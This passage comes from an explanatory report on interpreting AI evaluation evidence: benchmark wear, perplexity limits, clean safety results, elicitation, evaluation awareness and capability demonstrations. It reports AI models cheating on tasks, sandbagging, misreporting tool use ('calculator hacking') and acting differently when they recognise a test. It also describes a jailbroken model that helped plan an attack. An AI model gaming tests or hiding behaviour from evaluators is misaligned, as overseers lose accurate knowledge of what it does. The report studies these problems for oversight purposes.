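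Cheating has since become rarer in some models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by the security startup Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. Models from several other companies, including Google DeepMind and Nvidia, cheated at rates of 10% or more. Even a low rate could distort a time horizon if most of the cheating occurs on the few long tasks.

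### How tests wear out

A benchmark is informative only while some models fail it. The newsletter Understanding AI illustrates this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't trained on the answers cannot score much above 93%. By the time companies stopped reporting MMLU scores, a one-point gap between two models gave little information about either, and a score of 98% would have suggested that the model had trained on the answers.

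SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the standard test of AI programming. Its 500 tasks are real problem reports from open-source software projects. For each task, the model receives the code from before the repair and has to write a change that passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Some of the problems were in models' training data, which is hard to avoid when both the problems and the repairs are on the public internet. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions.

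Exposure in training raises the score and faulty marking lowers it, but these faults do not cancel out. If a test requires a particular function name that the problem report never mentions, a model that has memorised the original repair will pass, while a capable programmer who has not seen it will fail. A higher score on such tasks is evidence of memory rather than skill. Among the highest-scoring models, which already solve the ordinary tasks, these tasks may account for most of the difference in scores.

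The remedy is to write new and harder tasks, which is slow and expensive. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. This weakness had been hard to predict from coding scores. METR (2026) had already cautioned that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude.

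### How quickly a score dates

A sound score can still be out of date. When Mazeika and colleagues published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard that a client would accept. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort. This is a rise from about six to about 95 of the index's 230 private test projects in thirteen months. Anthropic's table gave about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so Fable 5.2's score would also have been a very poor estimate of other leading models' scores.

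Memorised answers probably don't explain the rise. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers, kept all but ten of them private, and checked that none of the project descriptions appeared in web searches.

The index covers work that a coding test leaves out. Each project contains a client's brief, the input files, and the finished work that a professional delivered. The projects span 23 categories, such as architecture, product design and video production. Professionals took 11.5 hours on the median project and 28.9 hours on average. The agent has to work out what the client wants, produce files that open properly, and make the result look professional. The work can't be marked automatically, so trained people compare it with the professional's, and they agree with one another more than 94% of the time.

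This does not mean that AI can do 41% of remote work. The researchers excluded projects that required talking to the client, that took time to show results (such as improving a site's search ranking), or that graders could not easily inspect on their website (such as back-end programming). Employees also have to deal with colleagues and decide what needs doing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

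### Perplexity as a public yardstick

Since people keep having to replace benchmarks, a measure on which models never reach the best possible score would be attractive. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a four-word text and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. It gives the words that do come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying the reciprocals gives 2 × 4 × 8 × 4 = 256, and the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1.

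Researchers usually quote the logarithm, which they call the loss. In the example it is about 1.39, and for a perfect predictor it is 0. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. (Real models predict fragments of words, called tokens.)

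OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's loss figures, which AI developers normally keep secret. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

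He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's chain of thought. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not name a first limit or a date. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a company statement of 30 November, called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

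Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss would make a poor limit because it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reproduces the comparison, which uses Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

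| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The capability scores come from a competitor, but OpenAI's own graph supports the point. The blogger thezvi noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Pachocki had listed this weakness himself.

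Kaplan's next objection is that loss is easy to game. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises the argument: a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse while the model stays as strong, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any word containing a Z, so the first Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite and it passes any limit. An auditor would spot that trick, but would find it harder to tell whether a company that changed how it splits text into tokens was cheating or doing ordinary research.

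The last objection is that if a rule capped only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and according to 凤凰网 it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

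OpenAI never proposed to use perplexity alone, so the two companies disagree less than the headlines suggested. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still think a limit would help if a reasonable third party adjudicated it. The published curves are useful to the public now, while no company has a reason to make its loss look bad. They show that each company's models have become better at predicting text, but not which company is ahead, because each measures loss on its own data. Outsiders also cannot repeat OpenAI's measurement, because the test text is its internal code.

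Training compute is another single number that doesn't reliably show how capable a model is. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in California's SB 53.

### Reading a reported score

A well-reported score establishes that a particular system can do a particular kind of task, under stated conditions, about as often as the figure says. This can be enough to settle an argument. After November 2026, nobody can reasonably maintain that AI agents are unable to complete freelance projects to a client's satisfaction. A score also supports a comparison between two models if the testers treated both alike and the gap is larger than the margin of error. For either purpose, a reader needs these details beside the number:

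- The exact model, its reasoning setting, and which safeguards were active.
- The number of tasks, their source, what they leave out, and whether the model could have seen the answers in training.
- The instructions and tools, with any limit on time or money.
- The number of attempts at each task, and how the testers chose between the results.
- Who or what did the marking, how often it is wrong, and how it treated cheating.
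- How well people do on the same tasks, and whether anyone measured this or only estimated it.
- The margin of error, and the range beyond which the test stops working.
- The date, who ran the test, and what other tests they ran but did not publish.

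## What a test that finds nothing can rule out

Much of the evidence in a safety report comes from tests in which the company looked for a dangerous ability or bad behaviour and found none. These clean results are harder to interpret than high scores, because one success proves that a model has an ability, while even a thousand failures show only that it failed with the prompts and tools the testers used, in the time they spent.

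A test that finds nothing can still be strong evidence if a dangerous system would probably have failed it. But such a system can pass because the testers ran too few trials to see a rare failure or did too little to elicit an ability, or because the model detected the test and behaved differently. Too little elicitation mostly undermines the claim that a system *cannot* do something, while the other two problems mostly undermine the claim that it *will not*.

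### Rare failures

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

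After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. A model with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses, but it would have a one-in-twenty chance of completing the test without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 runs are too few to establish that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million runs without a failure. A low failure rate also gives less protection against people who look for failures on purpose. If a safeguard fails 0.3% of the time, someone who can try 1,000 times has a 95% chance of getting past it at least once.

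The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers ran 50 scenarios 20 times each, and whether the model fails depends mainly on the scenario, they effectively have closer to 50 trials than 1,000, and the bound is about 6%. The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble real use, so a test of 1,000 polite requests in English puts no bound on the failure rate for angry requests in Hindi.

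The test also has to detect the failures that occur. Williams, Sheahan and other OpenAI researchers (2026) allowed for missed failures in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They audited about 700,000 ChatGPT messages after the release of GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehaviour. The rule of three would put the bound at about 1 in 233,000, but they claimed only 1 in 35,000 because they assumed their automated audit might miss any type that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once. Even the weaker bound assumes that the audit never misses a type that appears ten times, and the only evidence for that is one earlier case of a fairly common misbehaviour.

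### How hard the testers tried

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it. Besides giving the model tools and extra attempts, testers can rewrite the instructions, add worked examples, or train the model further on similar tasks. They can also train it to stop refusing, since a question it refuses scores zero, just like one it cannot answer.

In the same research, OpenAI wanted to test coding agents without running an unreleased model on live systems, so it had GPT-5.4 simulate the computer and make up what each command would have returned. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With a basic set-up, the judge picked the wrong one 11.6% of the time. The team then gave GPT-5.4 the record of the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past commands and responses,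 and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The model was the same throughout, so testers who had stopped at the basic set-up would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was bad at this task. Some of the gain came from giving it information rather than drawing out a skill, but people who want to misuse a model can give it information too.

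A failure counts as evidence of inability only if the report describes how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability. Besides the details that should accompany any score, readers need to know whether the tested version still refused requests, how long the testers worked on the instructions, and whether they trained the model on similar tasks. It especially helps to know whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped, because if so, they had not found the model's limit. Testers can also run the same test on a model that has already shown the ability. If that model fails too, the test is too weak for another model's failure to mean much.

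Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model from June 2026, is fairly open about how much testing the company did. For biological weapons, Anthropic ran automated tests on several snapshots and on a version without the trained-in safeguards, and reported the highest score for each test. It held no sessions with expert attackers, ran no trials with human participants, and did no dedicated attack testing for chemical weapons. The company's reason was that Sonnet 5 is less capable than its strongest models. The conclusion that Sonnet 5 cannot stand in for a world-leading weapons specialist therefore rests largely on the model's resemblance to the earlier Opus 4.8, and so depends on how well Opus 4.8 was tested.

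Extra effort may not help if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic reviewed some of Sonnet 5's transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and saw no sandbagging that would have changed the results. In the clearest case, the version without safeguards guessed that a biology question was part of a test and considered giving a superficial answer. Anthropic says the model decided against this, but the published reasoning also includes a plan to leave out some detail.

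### Models that recognise a test

That guess is an example of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that someone is testing it. If this awareness changes how the model behaves, a clean result is evidence only about its behaviour in tests.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, all small by current standards. In one, the models read 500 conversations and judged which came from tests. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Twenty-four models beat chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added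 about 0.07.

Much of this skill was just recognizing exam-like formatting. In another experiment, some prompts with real-use content looked like benchmark questions and some test prompts looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and several of the stronger models dropped to about chance.

To look for effects on safety, the researchers then gave 35 of the models 200 harmful requests, both plain and with four kinds of added framing. Of the 140 comparisons, 21 showed a statistically significant change in how often the model complied, but only one did when a keyword search, rather than a language model, marked the replies. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, with 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the reply, and with 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The lower rate when a grader was mentioned is therefore not clear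 evidence that the models behave better when they think they are being assessed.

These averages do not support Nayan and colleagues' description of test results as an optimistic upper bound on how safely a model will behave in use. They fit equally well with the idea that models become more careful whenever a request sounds serious. A closer study of one model, with 2,587 pairs of prompts, is also less alarming than its headline figure suggests. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the task was hypothetical, but compliance stayed at about 11%, and most of the difference was an increase in ambiguous answers.

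The study also used six measures of awareness, and only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. A company that reports a single figure for awareness therefore needs to say which kind it measured.

The Claude cards cover much more capable models. In one test of Mythos 5, a prescription for ten times the normal dose of the blood thinner warfarin was due to go out automatically with no pharmacist on duty. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the correct behaviour would be, and concluded that it should raise the alarm but not intervene. Anthropic counts such statements but believes the count is too low, so it also took two kinds of readings from inside the network and asked the model afterwards how likely each session was to be a test. All three methods showed high awareness of being tested across the company's automated audit,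 in which one AI model puts another through invented situations. But the methods agreed only weakly, so nobody can say precisely how often the model suspected a test.

Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 stated awareness of being tested in about 6% of audit transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. This rate is much higher than for earlier models. Anthropic reports "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

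A fall in stated awareness may not mean that a model recognises fewer tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the UK AI Security Institute's findings on two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%, but unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A card that gave only the figures for unprompted mentions would have suggested that awareness was declining.

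Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six open models. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no awareness of being tested, and an internal signal that could distinguish tests from real conversations hardly predicted which outputs would show it. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs stated this awareness so often that the results would have been unreliable.

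### Whether awareness changes the answers

A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons in text before answering. They found the neurons whose activity changed most when the model wrote that it was facing a test, and held them at their usual level. Such statements almost disappeared, and the model also refused fewer harmful requests. The loss of the statements explained only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusals, and about half of the fall occurred because the same neurons also make the model more likely to refuse. The fall therefore doesn't prove that the model had refused only because it thought it was being tested.

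Other work suggests the same. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which compliance differed by more than 1% between oversight conditions in only five of 25 models.

Some evidence suggests that models do behave differently when they think they are being tested. In experiments for *Value Leakage* (2026), a paper on models whose own values bias their answers, researchers added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The measured bias fell greatly in almost all the models. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work in which editing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly.

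These findings are compatible. Telling a model about a test changes the request it responds to, while a model may still recognize a test after a sentence saying so is deleted from its reasoning. The written statement is probably more a sign of that recognition than a cause of the model's behavior. If so, awareness may have affected the results even when a card reports few such statements, and the results may still be useful when it reports many.

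### Replaying real conversations

Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building it from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes how the company does this. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying information, and cuts each conversation off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. Automated graders then count each kind of misbehaviour, and the company uses the counts as a forecast it can check after release.

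When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real ones, but almost 100% of traditional tests. In the replayed conversations, GPT-5.2 was continuing exchanges that people had held with GPT-5.2. A new model that continues an older model's conversation might be more likely to suspect a test.

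The forecasts were useful but uneven. The median error was a factor of 1.5. Among kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. It had less of an advantage over assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one, which takes much less work. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

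OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, meaning that the team filed them in advance. The research paper adds that the team improved the simulation and filed new forecasts after the model's release, before any member had looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected two errors in the rival forecasts, both of which had made its own method look better by comparison.

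For ordinary chat, deployment simulation removes most of the cues that let a model recognize a test. It helps less with rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. It is almost no help with elicitation, because few of the people in those conversations were trying to find the most a model could do. The study of ChatGPT traffic also excluded business accounts, developers who use the models through the API, and conversations with attached files.

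Anthropic has similarly built some of its audit scenarios from real coding sessions. It found that Mythos 5 was less suspicious of these than of invented scenarios, but still more suspicious than in real work. For some dangers, there are no real sessions to replay. One audit scenario asks a purchasing assistant to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. A model might well suspect a test if it received that request in real use, in which case its suspicion during the audit would not make the audit less realistic. Anthropic cannot tell whether it would, because it has no comparable real sessions.

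### Looking inside the model, and watching it after release

Developers can try to detect test awareness inside the network and discount the results it affects, instead of disguising the test. Donnelly and colleagues checked whether current methods can do this. They trained an open model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. The sign let them check each method's predictions. They tried three families of internal methods, including ten versions of the kind of probe Anthropic uses, and none reliably predicted which answers would contain the sign. The study used only one artificially trained model, but that model relied on conspicuous cues, which should have made detection easier.

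Developers can also suppress the internal signal and watch for changes in behaviour. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 and saw generally limited changes, which is one reason it remains fairly confident in its tests. This is better evidence than a count of statements, if the suppression worked. A large change would have been harder to interpret, because Feng and colleagues showed that neurons involved in awareness can also drive refusal directly. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need access to models' internals, because awareness increasingly affects tests for deception. For now, internal measurements can give evaluators reason to doubt a clean result, but not proof that it is sound.

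Monitoring after release avoids the question of whether a test resembles real use. It can also narrow the elicitation gap, since millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. In Anthropic's experience, released models have behaved broadly as it expected from its tests, which is some reassurance about the tests for similar models.

But monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, and the limits on sample size still apply. OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4 covered days 7 to 21 after release. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, so two weeks in which an audit finds nothing are weak evidence about later months. Their graders also needed to read the model's chain of thought to catch some kinds of deception, and would miss them if future models' chains of thought revealed less.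 Developers cannot monitor most use of models whose weights they have published, so tests before release matter more for those models than for ChatGPT.

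## Public demonstrations of capability

In a public demonstration, a developer or someone else with access shows an audience a system succeeding at a task. A single success proves that the system can do the task, whereas a test that finds no sign of a capability leaves doubt about whether the system lacks it. The audience still does not know how often the system succeeds, what a success costs, how much people helped, or whether the system could do a slightly different task.

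### One success out of how many?

A system's success rate is hard to judge from a demonstration because the audience seldom knows how many attempts the demonstrator made. Suppose a system succeeds at a task one time in ten, and attempts are independent. The chance that it fails twenty times in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so somebody who records twenty attempts has about an 88% chance of having at least one success to show.

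Suppose one system succeeds at a task nine times in ten and another succeeds one time in ten. If the demonstrator has to show the first attempt, a success favours the better system by a likelihood ratio of 9. If the demonstrator can pick the best of twenty attempts, the better system will almost always have a success to show, and the worse one will have one 88% of the time, so the ratio drops to 1/0.88, or about 1.14. The video would still prove that the system can do the task, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether the system is reliable.

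Demonstrators can choose which tasks to show, as well as which attempts. A system that solves only one problem in a hundred has a 95% chance of solving at least one out of 300.

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an unreleased version of its Astra model. Each answered a question on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost of each result at under $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

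The number of problems attempted is public for a later, larger batch. In October an internal model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and produced 372 families of related results, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). That is roughly one family for every eleven problems, and OpenAI could have tried much harder on each. If the August model had succeeded at the same rate, and its failures had cost as much as its successes, each result would have cost about $21,500 instead of $2,000. This is still very little for a problem that had been stuck for a decade, so not knowing how many problems the August model attempted hardly affects the case that it is good at mathematics. The number would matter more to a company estimating what the same system would cost for its own research.

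### GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems

Showing only selected results can make a real ability look more reliable than it is. In October 2025, OpenAI went further and announced an achievement that had not happened. Kevin Weil, a manager at the company, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

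The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, objected at once. On his site, "open" means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published papers that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

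The solutions were correct, so checking only the mathematics would not have revealed the error, which was about where they came from. GPT-5 had demonstrated a different and useful ability, finding relevant papers in a scattered literature. The mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that this kind of help was AI's most immediate value to the field. Bloom could correct the claim quickly because it concerned particular problems on a public list that he maintained. A vaguer claim, such as that GPT-5 had begun to do original mathematics, would have been harder to refute.

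The October correction was embarrassing, but it was not evidence that AI models were unable to solve such problems. About seven months later, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model.

### Results that anyone can check

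For some tasks, checking an answer is far easier than finding it, so the demonstrator can leave the checking to the audience. The security of RSA encryption depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into the two primes that somebody multiplied to make it. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X and said that it divides the 260-digit number RSA-260.

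Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, prints RSA-260 and both of its factors. Readers can check the result without trusting Lu or Cognition, because a computer can multiply the factors in an instant. They can also check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 581 and 379, 581 × 379 is 220,199, and RSA-260 ends in 199.

But the digits do not show how Lu found them. The next day, Hall (2026), in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, reported that Lu had seemingly not used any AI, though posts from the account of Devin, Cognition's AI coding agent, conflicted with this. Lu mentioned pencil and paper, perhaps as a joke. He published the details on 9 September, and Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) summarises them. Lu had used a well-known algorithm and heavily optimised open-source software. The work,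 spread over many graphics processors, took about 4,900 processor-days and would have cost about $414,000. Devin agents had helped write and tune the code and organise the computation.

So for six days, people could be certain that the factors were right while believing something false about AI's part in finding them. With the details known, the episode is good evidence that AI agents can help an expert speed up existing software, but it is no evidence of a new way to break codes. By Lu's estimate, the most expensive stage cost about a tenth as much as it would with the best publicly known method.

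Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher broke the record again 16 days later, factoring RSA-896 with the help of Claude and idle processors. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) adds that the computation took ten days on up to 2,048 processors, and that the researcher, Stephen Weis, did not regard it as a threat to RSA-2048, a commonly used key size. Cook estimates that breaking a key of that size would take about ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260.

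In late November a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, and Elon Musk wrote that he had heard this from several people. Nobody produced evidence. A company that could do it could easily prove it by publishing the factors of the 2048-bit number on the challenge list. This would not reveal its method, as Lu's six days of silence about his own method showed. The absence of published factors is weaker evidence that nobody has succeeded, because a company might keep quiet to avoid a panic.

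Proof checkers have made it much easier to verify long mathematical proofs, which could once occupy specialists for years. In the language Lean, an author writes out every step formally, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture bears on problems such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. It implies that even slightly beating the best known approximation for that problem is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof, so anybody with the software and some skill can confirm it without trusting the company or following the argument. thezvi reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts in the release, and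 that none of the three had a Lean proof.

A proof checker confirms only the formal version of a proof. People still have to check that its definitions and final statement mean what mathematicians think they mean, and that any accompanying paper describes the same proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University found that the code written for the Lean proof checker does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers who believed a computer had checked the paper's argument were still mistaken.

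To check a proof, outsiders also need access to it. In late October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but at first showed it only to a committee of five physicists. Until the committee accepted the proof in November, the public had only the company's claim that it was correct.

Even a published, correct Lean proof does not show how much people contributed to it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, in 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge says in the Associated Press report *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that Claude far outpaced him near the end. This suggests that his own ideas mattered more earlier, but nobody could work out from the code how much more. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who takes the computer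 verification very seriously, says in the same report that he does not understand the proof yet.

A demonstration does not show its cost either. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI put millions of dollars of computing into the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven that includes Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and Riemann. The article calls such results an unusual form of marketing, and customers should not expect an ordinary subscription to buy that much computing. It also mentions an academic who suspects that OpenAI's model drew on his unpublished work on Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI denies. As with the Erdős problems, the dispute is about where a solution came from, which cannot be determined by checking the proof in Lean.

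### Demonstrations for lawmakers

Few legislators will run a proof checker, but several groups have shown them AI systems at work. On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that campaigned for AI safety laws, brought research groups from 14 universities to a US House of Representatives office building. Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staff tried tools that produced audio deepfakes, among other things. The Center wrote in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) that it was confident the event would help motivate Congress to legislate. It gave no evidence of an effect, but it was writing only two days after the event, when there was unlikely to be any.

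The founders of the nonprofit CivAI, software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, demonstrate AI capabilities by using public AI tools and details from people's online profiles to create fake emails, images and news stories about those people. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a session for legislative staff in Sacramento in May 2025. Josh Lowenthal, a member of the California Assembly, let CivAI copy his voice and face and called the results "strikingly accurate". Lowenthal could judge the likeness because he knows his own voice and face, but his judgment does not establish how often such a fake would deceive a colleague.

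CivAI's founders have testified before a Texas House committee and presented to a group of legislators from several states, but CivAI does not recommend particular laws. An Arizona official used its material with election staff from all 15 of the state's counties and said many more people now told him they understood the problem.

On 22 April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed briefing for all House members on "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards have been removed. Nickel (2026) reported in the Politico article *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* that members could question the models directly. Researchers from a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism centre also presented a comparison in which an ordinary model refused to help plan an attack and an altered one complied.

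Since the members chose their own questions, the organisers could less easily show only successes. The briefing established that some models will answer requests that ordinary chatbots refuse, and Representative Andy Ogles came away thinking that most of the tools were easy to obtain. The briefing was much weaker evidence of how dangerous the answers are. The organisers concealed the models' names, and neither the committee's statement nor the Politico report mentions a check on whether the answers were correct or would help an attacker more than a web search. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, remarked that one answer had come in under three seconds, but its speed does not show that it was correct.

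Anthropic gave the same committee a live demonstration of its model Mythos in May, according to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). Members watched it find flaws in software and reason about them. The company had held the model back from the public because of this ability, so members could not try it on their own.

There is little evidence that any of these events had an effect. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that committee members said the April briefing had given them new urgency about regulating AI. Around the time of the Mythos demonstration, CyberScoop reported that the chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee was planning a hearing and that Democrats were asking for a classified briefing. But many House members were already worried. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly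 to talk about AI* (2026) describes a roundtable on 16 April, six days before the jailbreak briefing, at which each lawmaker voiced anxieties about the technology. There seems to be no published evidence that a demonstration changed a vote or produced a law. To find out, researchers would have to compare members who attended with similar members who did not, but those who attend are probably more worried to begin with.

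### Whom a demonstration can persuade

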